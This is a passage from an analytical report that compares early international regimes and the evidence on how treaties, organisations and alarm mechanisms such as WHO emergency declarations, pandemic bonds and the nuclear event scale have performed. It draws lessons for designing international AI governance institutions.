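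The General Assembly adopted a revised agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions (*Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). The new terms, set out in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), removed the members' duty to finance a mine, the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits. They also required the Authority to follow an "evolutionary approach", setting up its organs as they were needed, and its secretariat to do the Enterprise's work until there was mining to do.

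The new text also contained a trigger. If a state requests rules for commercial mining because one of its companies intends to apply, the Authority's Council has two years to complete them. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider any pending application and can approve it provisionally. The Pacific state of Nauru used this clause in 2021. This forced governments to negotiate, but they had not agreed on a set of rules when the two years expired in July 2023. Nauru's company had not yet applied by then.

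Members of the International Seabed Authority had still not agreed on rules for extracting seabed minerals in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Authority has had rules for exploration since 2000, but its members remain divided over whether to permit extraction, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. Many companies with exploration contracts have spent less than they planned, which they attribute to the missing extraction rules. On 24 July the Authority's Council agreed on a roadmap for the remaining work (Hong, 2026).

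Commercial deep-sea mining had not begun anywhere by November 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). That month the United States auctioned its first leases, for exploration off American Samoa. The Authority has no power over these waters because they are under American jurisdiction. The greater challenge to the Authority is The Metals Company's application to mine in international waters under a 1980 American law. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A veteran delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that mining without agreed international rules "can no longer be ruled out".

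The founders also misjudged what people would worry about. During the talks of the early 1990s, delegates removed the environment from their list of problems because they no longer found it controversial. Environmental damage is now the main argument against mining. As Sparenberg explains, people once thought the deep seabed was bleak and largely lifeless, but biologists now know it supports a diverse and slow-growing ecosystem.

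The Authority still gives opponents of mining a place to object before the damage is done, and its exploration contracts require environmental studies. But in more than thirty years it has not finished the rules it was created to write, and a powerful state that never joined may allow mining without them.

### Two treaties for space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was signed two and a half years before the first Moon landing. It forbids states to claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons in orbit. It created no organisation, and its broad principles left much to be settled later. Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 116 parties, including all the main space powers.

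The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to set up an international regime for exploiting them once exploitation was about to become feasible. It has 17 parties, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Mayer (2022) points out in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* that none of them launches its own astronauts or plans to.

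The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Moon Agreement of 1979 were both early, so timing alone cannot explain why far more states joined the first. In January 1967 neither Washington nor Moscow could be sure of reaching the Moon first, and a ban on territorial claims protected each of them if the other won. This fits the "veil of uncertainty" theory, which holds that parties agree more easily on rules when they don't know whom the rules will favor. By 1979 it was fairly clear which countries might mine the Moon, and the agreement called for them to share the proceeds with countries that could not. Negotiators working on rules for seabed mining had faced the same problem.

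Leaving the details of the regime until the technology was closer did not help the Moon Agreement either, because leading states objected to its underlying principle. A founding text can postpone decisions about staff, budgets and technical limits more safely than it can postpone settling who will own the gains.

### Two weapons bans

Blinding lasers were close to deployment when states banned them. By the mid-1990s Chinese and American developers had built portable systems that could damage soldiers' eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. More than 100 states have joined the protocol.

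The protocol is narrow and allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. Armies therefore gave up little, and they had other ways to disable an enemy. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. The ban may be the reason, or armies may have found the weapon less useful than its designers hoped.

The United States renounced its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

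The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

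If the negotiators had insisted on inspections, there would probably have been no treaty, because the Soviet Union consistently refused to admit foreign inspectors in those years. Their more avoidable mistake was to leave members no easy way to strengthen the treaty later. Members spent six years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets, since a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

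The technology also changed after the treaty was signed. Scientists first moved genes between organisms in the laboratory in 1972 and 1973, and Soviet researchers later used such methods to try to make germs more dangerous. The ban covered this work because it defined the forbidden act by its purpose instead of listing particular germs, but nobody was checking whether states complied.

### Strict rules that loosened

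New genetic methods known as recombinant DNA led to an early attempt at domestic regulation. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest work. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous.

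The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments. Many of the restrictions were based on guesses, because nobody had experience of the danger.

The NIH then paid for tests of the danger. In one set of experiments, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Other work showed that the weakened bacterial strain commonly used in laboratories survived poorly in the human gut. The agency relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and exempted most routine experiments over the next few years. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in the early 1980s, so the rules had not stopped the industry.

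The 1976 precautions did take time and money, and the biologist James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, came to think them unnecessary. Judging by what happened, the alarm was false, but it did fairly little harm because a single agency could rewrite its own guidelines. Congress considered several bills on the research in 1977 but passed none. If it had written the precautions into law, scientists would have had to persuade legislators to undo them. Such lock-in makes acting too early more harmful because unnecessary rules are harder to remove.

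The guidelines also let biologists learn from the work while limiting the harm it could do, an approach consistent with Gans's model. But a single country set them, largely for laboratories that depended on its grants. An international body would find it harder to loosen its rules if some members benefited from keeping competitors restricted.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Agreement | What it came before | What it asked of those with the technology | Could the rules change easily? | Outcome |
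|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | Proof of harm | Replace some chemicals | Yes, by a vote of members | Near-complete phase-out |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | The Moon landing | Give up claims nobody had made | No | Wide membership |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Wide use | Give up one minor weapon | No | No known large-scale use |
| US DNA guidelines, 1976 | Most of the research | Contain the experiments | Yes, by one agency | Relaxed from 1979 |
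| Seabed rules, 1982 | Any commercial mining | Share technology and money | No | Rewritten in 1994 |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Any mining in space | Share future resources | No | 17 parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Genetic engineering | Give up a class of weapon, on trust | No | Large secret Soviet programme |

Both groups include cases with few producers. Having few producers made the ozone talks easier, but only a few countries could have mined the seabed or the Moon, so each refusal did more damage. Narrow scope helped states agree on blinding lasers, but it does not secure compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention was also confined to one kind of weapon and was still violated.

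The availability of substitutes explains more. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and armies had weapons other than blinding lasers. But a substitute helps only if governments accept it as one. American leaders thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary, but Soviet leaders built germ weapons despite having a large nuclear arsenal.

Easy revision mattered most where the founders had made a mistake. Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened limits that were too weak, and the NIH loosened ones that were too strict. Changing the seabed rules took four years of talks and a second treaty. The Outer Space Treaty and the laser protocol have lasted without an easy way to change them, perhaps because they require little of their members.

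The outcomes seem to match most closely how much the leading states had to give up. Early agreements worked when those states gave up little or could profit from the change, and failed when they had to hand over future gains or when one of them wanted to cheat and nobody could check. An AI inspectorate would require large concessions from the United States and China, and it would face the same problem as the biological weapons treaty, because the same facility can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. A fund for computing power has better prospects than the seabed regime had, because it would share something that already exists.

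*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) recommends the protocol as a model for addressing other threats to the planet. For AI, the protocol's procedure may be easier to copy than its success. A founding agreement could let members vote to change a technical threshold, such as how much computing power makes a training run subject to inspection, but require ratification for any new kind of duty. Members would need to limit what a vote can change, since states will hesitate to join a body that can outvote them on security.

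### How much seven cases can show

The Vienna Convention shows that states can found a body before a shock and set a date in advance for strengthening it. Founding one early does not guarantee that its rules will be ready on time, as the seabed regime shows.

Seven cases cannot establish which feature caused success. Suppose four of them count as successes and an irrelevant feature is present in four of the seven. That feature will match the successes perfectly by chance one time in 35. Someone who tries ten such features, all unrelated to one another, has about a one in four chance of finding at least one perfect match. The features in the table are also related to one another, so the cases cannot show what each contributes.

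Which cases count as successes is also debatable. Some scholars would count the Biological Weapons Convention as one, because nearly every state has joined it and none openly defends having such weapons. The Outer Space Treaty would look less successful if a state put a nuclear weapon in orbit next year.

Like the disasters that led to institutions, these seven cases are a biased sample, because all of them led to an adopted text. Including rejected proposals such as the Baruch Plan would make acting early look harder, and dangers that laboratories or companies dealt with quietly would make it look less necessary.

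## Statistical studies of treaties and international organisations

Some political scientists and lawyers compare hundreds of treaties or organisations rather than studying a few closely. They learn how often something happens, not just that it can, but they know much less about each case and have to define "worked" or "died" in a way that lets them count cases.

### Do treaties achieve what they are for?

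In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of every quantitative study they could find of treaties' effects. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then used a meta-analysis to combine the results of the 82 better studies into one estimate.

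In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

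The study also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. If that finding is right, an AI inspectorate that could report violations but not punish them would be less likely to work.

However, enforcement clauses may be more a sign of willing members than a cause of good behaviour, because states accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply. To compare results on child labour with results on pollution, the team converted each one into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's imprecision). These scores are better evidence of whether a treaty had an effect than of how large the effect was. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 20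 per cent, with a standard error of 10, and another cuts it by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5. The first scores 2 and the second scores 4, although the first cuts pollution by far more.

A treaty can have an effect that studies fail to detect. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to tell whether they work, yet they conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The average effect of environmental treaties can be close to zero even though the Montreal Protocol worked.

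They also found that treaties negotiated in economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated in UN agencies did not. Economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, however, so this difference may partly reflect the result for trade treaties. Larger forums tended to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because consensus among many governments dilutes the text.

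The studies also found larger effects when measuring from signature than from ratification, and no effects when measuring from entry into force. Hoffman attributes this to the contact and shared expectations that build up during negotiations. If so, talks about AI could do some good years before any treaty took effect. Another possible explanation is that governments sign once they have already begun to change.

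### How often organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) were dead, meaning they had merged, been replaced, formally ended or shown no activity for more than ten years.

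The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them, about 8 per cent of all 561 organisations, died within a decade. Successors replaced 61 and another 40 merged or were absorbed, so nearly half of the dead organisations passed on at least some of their work. States dissolved 58, let 48 fade away and allowed only 4 to expire under their founding treaties. Only about a fifth of all the organisations are known to have ended without a formal successor or a merger in two centuries, so governments that create an AI body too early should not count on its disappearing.

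Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then estimated the risk of death for different kinds of organisation with a proportional hazards model, which compares how soon organisations in each group die while holding other recorded features constant. Technical and scientific bodies died at a rate about 40 per cent lower than economic ones. If mergers and successions count as survival, security organisations died at a rate about 80 per cent higher than economic ones. An AI body that moved from technical standards to inspecting strategically important systems might therefore go from a group with one of the lowest death rates to the group with the highest.

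The First World War shows the same pattern on a small scale. Of 47 organisations that existed when it began, 16 died during the war or in the decade after it, including 2 of the 19 technical bodies and both security bodies. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure may make no difference to an organisation's survival, that several departures raise the risk of death, and that the departure of a regional power can prompt reform.

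Some of the estimates are less reliable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that organisations with more members live longer, but she warns that the causation may run the other way, because successful organisations attract members. In her model, European bodies are also seven times as likely to die as global ones, all else equal. But regional bodies usually restrict their membership, which is associated with a much lower risk of death in the same model. It is safer to compare the raw death rates, which were 41 per cent for regional organisations and 28 per cent for global ones.

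Her sample leaves out bodies that other organisations create, so it would exclude the UN's AI panel and include WAICO. It also mixes small commodity boards with very large organisations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates, with only 21 deaths since 1815.

### Organisations that linger

An organisation can also survive and do very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classified each one, year by year, as living, "zombie" or dead. A living organisation met at least once that year, and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance, language and other basic features would predict. A zombie still showed some activity, but its members traded less than predicted. A dead organisation had stopped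 operating. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's performance, because it can fall short after a war or recession that no secretariat could have prevented, or boom because of some other agreement. It also misses successes in other areas. The West African body ECOWAS made little progress on trade but became good at peacekeeping. Gray gets much the same results in further tests that control for such changes of mission. The large number of zombie organisations matters more than their exact share.

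She thinks the staff explain much of the difference. Organisations did better when their secretariats had some independence and were in cities where capable people wanted to live. She estimated a city's appeal from the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for hardship postings. The Caribbean organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous, and had trouble filling senior posts after conditions there worsened. Hardship pay may partly reflect problems in the surrounding region, so its link to staff quality is indirect. For an AI inspectorate, competing with salaries at AI companies would be a bigger worry than the choice of city.

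A dormant organisation can still be useful. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes "politically useful dormancy", in which an organisation preserves its legal authority, records and contacts at little cost until governments want them again. The OEEC, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, had lost its purpose by the late 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961. The World Bank was also stuck in a narrow role in the 1950s but expanded into development policy and research in the 1960s.

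Gray chose these two cases because they recovered, so they cannot show how often recovery happens. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that most organisations with no sign of activity for over ten years stay inactive. Governments might therefore benefit from keeping an unused AI body open for a few years in case they need it later, but they should probably stop funding it after ten years of inactivity.

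The 2026 brief also distinguishes two reasons why some international bodies are inactive. Some lack staff or skills, which money can fix. Others have members who do not want them to act, which neither money nor a new charter will fix. Governments will need to know which reason applies when they review the UN's AI panel and dialogue in 2027.

### Exits and expiry dates

States can also use the text of an agreement to plan for their own mistakes. In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos studied how often they do so, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Researchers recorded each agreement's clauses and the problems it was meant to solve.

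Most agreements in the sample have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. An end date also works as a renegotiation clause, since members who want the agreement to continue have to discuss it again. About 70 per cent of the agreements let a member withdraw, and 19 per cent contain an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation in specified circumstances without leaving.

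Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), tests when states choose a limited term for an agreement. They choose one more often when they are unsure how the agreement's benefits will turn out and when they dislike taking risks, and less often when a limited term is burdensome. Uncertainty about AI is very high, so her result predicts that states would want an expiry date in an AI agreement.

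This is consistent with only four organisations having ended by expiry, because most organisations have no fixed term and states can extend those that do. An AI inspectorate with an end date would be unusual among international organisations but ordinary among treaties.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it counts clauses without measuring whether they work. A withdrawal clause that states are afraid to use looks the same in the data as one that makes members keep their commitments. The sample also contains only agreements that states reached, so it cannot show how many negotiations would have failed without a flexible term.

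### Steady change or sudden bursts

*Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2018) sorts the decisions of several international organisations by subject and measures how each subject's share changed over time. If the changes came from many small, unrelated influences, they would follow a bell curve. There were more years with almost no change, and more large jumps, than a bell curve predicts. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and the usual explanation is that the need for agreement blocks change until the pressure for it is strong enough.

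So a quiet decade at an AI body would not prove that it could never act. But the measure tracks which subjects an organisation deals with, so a burst of declarations can look like a burst of binding rules. The measure also doesn't predict when the next burst will come.

One possible cause is a focusing event, a sudden and visible shock that draws political attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, using congressional testimony to measure legislators' attention. Disasters of similar size had different effects. Earthquakes helped an organised community of scientists and engineers who already had proposals to promote. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Nuclear accidents set two entrenched camps against each other.

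This fits Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready when a policy window opens. However, Birkland's evidence comes only from the US Congress, and several further steps separate congressional attention from an agreement between the United States and China.

### From negotiation to legal force

Even a willing government may have to wait for others to ratify. The delays below come from selected agreements, so they show how wide the range is but not what is typical.

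| Agreement | Adopted or opened for signature | In force | Delay | Consent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 month | Any 3 states |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months | 3 named states and 40 others |
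| Protocol on illicit tobacco trade | 2012 | 2018 | About 6 years | Any 40 states |
| Law of the Sea | December 1982 | November 1994 | 12 years | Any 60 states |
| Nuclear test ban | September 1996 | Not in force | – | 44 named states |

The tobacco dates come from *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which also warns that the costs of negotiating a treaty come early and the benefits late. From the start of negotiations to entry into force, the nuclear notification convention took just over five months and the Law of the Sea convention took 21 years.

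Much of the delay depends on which states must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states, including the United States and China, and neither has ratified it. Either country could block an AI treaty for decades if ratification by both were required. A treaty that required neither might take effect quickly but leave out most frontier AI. Governments could apply some duties provisionally before the treaty takes effect, as the oil importers did in 1974.

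### Two states and a few companies

These samples suggest that governments thinking of building an institution early should worry more that it will linger than that it will die suddenly or grow unstoppably. A small body with an expiry date, a review before that date and a staff it can afford to keep would limit the losses from a false alarm. The evidence is much weaker on whether such a body would reduce the danger if the alarm were real.

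Most of these studies treat states or organisations as comparable units, which is part of the difficulty. If an AI treaty changed the conduct of 150 governments but not that of the United States or China, it would look like a success in a data set that counted every state equally, yet it would have almost no effect on the training of frontier systems. Similarly, WAICO could survive for a century, helped by a large membership and a technical mandate, without ever inspecting an American company.

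Treaty enforcement methods also transfer poorly to AI. Expulsion from a trade agreement hurts because the other members control markets that the offender wants access to. A body that shared computing power could threaten to cut off members that depended on it, but it would have little to withhold from the two countries that own most of the computers. AI companies are not parties to treaties, so an international body can usually enforce rules on them only through their home governments.

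A capability that doubled every four months would double fifteen times during even a five-year treaty term. An expiry date would let governments close or redesign a failed institution, but they would need a quicker procedure, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments by vote, to keep an institution's technical rules up to date during the term.

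## How alarm systems in health, finance and nuclear safety have performed

The treaties in those samples mostly let each member decide when a danger has become serious. In a few fields, governments have agreed on an alarm in advance, and some have gone off often enough to have a track record. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency. The World Bank tried a purely numerical trigger, bank supervisors use a formula they may overrule, and nuclear regulators rate accidents on a scale.

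### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They do not set a minimum number of cases or deaths.

The process normally starts in the country with the outbreak. Its officials ask whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to reply.

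The WHO Director-General consults the affected government and, if they still disagree after 48 hours, can declare an emergency anyway. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. Under the current rules, set out in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), the Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers. These expire after three months unless WHO extends them, and governments do not have to follow them.

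### Five declarations

| Outbreak | First report or confirmation | Declaration | Delay | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 1 week | About 18,500 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 4½ months | About 11,300 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 11½ months | About 2,300 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 1 month | About 7 million |
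| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | 5,678 by 17 November 2026 |

Critics of the 2009 response objected mainly to what followed the declaration. On 11 June WHO moved to phase 6, the top of a separate pandemic scale that measured how widely a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Most people who caught the virus were mildly ill, and in 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. WHO had also kept the committee members' names secret, which made it harder to answer suspicions about their links to drug companies.

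An outside review of WHO's response to the 2009 flu pandemic found in 2011 no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO, but faulted it for not measuring severity properly. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many more than laboratories had confirmed. The pandemic did come, so the alarm was not simply false. But WHO's trigger for declaring a pandemic measured only spread, while governments had tied it to purchases that made sense only for a severe disease.

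In 2014 WHO was too slow to declare Ebola an international emergency. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the outbreak in West Africa was out of control, but WHO waited until August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials had worried about angering the affected governments and harming their economies. The declaration helped to bring in money and foreign troops. Ilesanmi (2026), in *Delayed international support has hampered efforts to contain and treat Ebola*, writes that Britain expanded treatment and safe burials in Sierra Leone while the United States provided logistics in Liberia. An earlier declaration would probably have saved lives, though nobody can say how many, because governments might still have been slow to send help.

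The committee on Covid-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until the committee met again on 30 January, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases. Many governments then did little until March. They paid much more attention after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the word had no legal effect under the regulations. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month. The committee's week of delay in January therefore mattered less than the weeks that governments lost after the declaration.

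### The higher alarm level

When Covid-19 emerged, the International Health Regulations did not define a pandemic, and WHO and its members were slow to respond, according to Think Global Health. The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 therefore added a "pandemic emergency" level. PAHO (2024), WHO's regional organisation for the Americas, says the new level should trigger more effective international collaboration.

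A pandemic emergency must involve a communicable disease that spreads widely, exceeds the capacity of health systems and causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid action across governments and societies. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full.

A pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm, sends a stronger signal than an ordinary emergency but obliges governments to do little more. Under the amended articles on vaccines and other health products, WHO must help countries obtain these products in either kind of emergency.

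The amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. This is faster than waiting for ratifications, but it also makes it easy for a reluctant state to opt out. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, writes that the United States started the amendment process. The United States then formally rejected the amendments, as did a few other countries, according to South Centre (2025), a research body of developing countries.

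### A fast alarm in 2026

On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, after reports that four health workers had died within four days, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa. Two days later WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency, the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the emergency committee (WHO, 2026). On 19 May the committee agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

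In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros applied the criteria one by one. The Congolese province of Ituri had only eight confirmed cases, but it also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. He concluded that the outbreak might be much larger than the figures showed, and acted without waiting for better data.

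Yet this became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. The Democratic Republic of Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). One reason is that the virus circulated for some time before anyone detected it. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) connects the late detection to American aid cuts, which put thousands of community health workers out of work. The two-day delay in the table starts at laboratory confirmation, so it excludes the earlier undetected spread, when an alarm was most needed.

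Funding was also slow to arrive, although WHO released $3.9 million from its own emergency fund within days. Donors eventually committed about $2.9 billion in cash and goods, but two-thirds of the pledged funds had not arrived when deaths passed 5,000, according to Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*. UN agencies and their partners reported in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that late pay for health workers was slowing the response.

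The international 100 Days Mission, an outside programme, did start automatically. It aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a declaration, and the count began on 17 May, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). The 100 days ended on 25 August, but regulators had still not approved a vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus in late October.

Uganda did much better after the same declaration. It had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But Uganda began with two imported cases, whereas Congo had a large hidden epidemic in a war zone. Comparing the two countries is therefore a poor way to judge the declaration's value, and Congo might have fared even worse without it. The comparison does show that an alarm cannot replace people who can find and isolate the sick.

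### Pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to take judgement out of the decision altogether. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar cover through swaps. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions before July 2020, some or all of their money would go to poor countries instead of being returned to them.

For Ebola, the insurance paid nothing until 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country. The outbreak also had to be growing and at least twelve weeks old. Above those minimums, the payment rose with the number of deaths.

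The Congolese Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 killed about 2,300 people, nine times the minimum the bonds required for a payout. But the bonds paid nothing, because only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. A separate fund, financed by donors and controlled by officials, gave about $60 million.

The formula did release money for Covid-19, but only after the firm that checked the figures confirmed on 17 April 2020 that the outbreak met the conditions. That was eleven weeks after WHO declared its emergency, and laboratories had by then confirmed more than two million cases. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. The World Bank dropped its plan for a second set of bonds.

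The formula worked as written. Investors wanted conditions they could price and nobody could manipulate. Each added condition made a needless payment less likely, but also made payment in a real emergency less likely or later. The conditions on deaths depended on official counts, which are slowest and least complete where laboratories are scarce.

A numerical trigger protects against the political pressure that WHO officials felt in 2014, because nobody has to offend a government by choosing to raise the alarm. But the pressure moves to the earlier negotiation, when states, donors or investors choose the numbers. A person can respond to a danger that the drafters did not foresee, as Tedros did when he gave weight to suspected cases, but can also hesitate. A committee may consider the side effects of an alarm instead of the criteria for raising one. In 2019 WHO's committee declined to recommend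 an emergency declaration over Ebola in Congo, partly because it saw no added benefit in one.

### A formula that officials may overrule

Bank supervisors combine a numerical formula with official judgement. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on banking rules, adopted a capital requirement that rises when lending grows unusually fast. Its main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and that ratio's long-term trend. Under the formula, the suggested amount of extra capital starts rising from zero once the gap passes 2 percentage points and reaches 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. National officials can depart from the formula but should explain why.

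The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, publishes the gap for more than 40 economies, so anyone can check the gap's record. In 2016 the BIS put China's gap at 30 points, three times the level it regarded as a sign of a possible banking crisis within three years, but no such crisis followed.

That looks like a false alarm, but the Chinese government began to restrict risky lending at about the same time, so it may have been a correct alarm that people acted on. An AI alarm would be just as hard to judge. If governments responded to it and nothing terrible happened, sceptics could say the danger had never been real, and no one could prove them wrong from the record alone.

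False alarms are also common when the danger is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 years of national records come shortly before a banking crisis. An indicator that detects two-thirds of those years will give 40 correct warnings. If it also gives a warning in one in ten of the other 940 years, it will produce 94 false ones, so about 70 per cent of its warnings will be wrong. This may be acceptable if the response is to have banks hold a little extra capital, but it would be harder to accept if each warning led to a new treaty organisation.

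An indicator can also cover the wrong countries. Before 2008 the International Monetary Fund regularly screened emerging economies for signs of financial trouble, but not the United States, where the crisis began.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, runs from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The rating depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety precautions. Each country rates its own events, and the IAEA passes the ratings on to others.

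After the tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the country's regulator provisionally rated the accident 3 that night. It raised the rating to 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. A rating of 7 implies an accident about a hundred times more severe than a rating of 5. Most of the radioactive release had happened in March, and the French regulator had already rated the accident 6 by 15 March.

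The Japanese regulator had reasons for caution. The highest ratings depend on how much radioactive material has escaped, and the disaster had cut power to many of the instruments that could have measured it. But the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it was rating an accident in the industry it was supposed to supervise. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012.

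The slow rating probably did limited harm because no emergency measure depended on it. On 12 March, when the official rating was still no higher than 4, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. The scale was designed to explain accidents to the public. If the AI incident scales proposed since then are to trigger institutional action, the people who assign ratings will need much faster access to evidence and will face more pressure to keep the ratings low.

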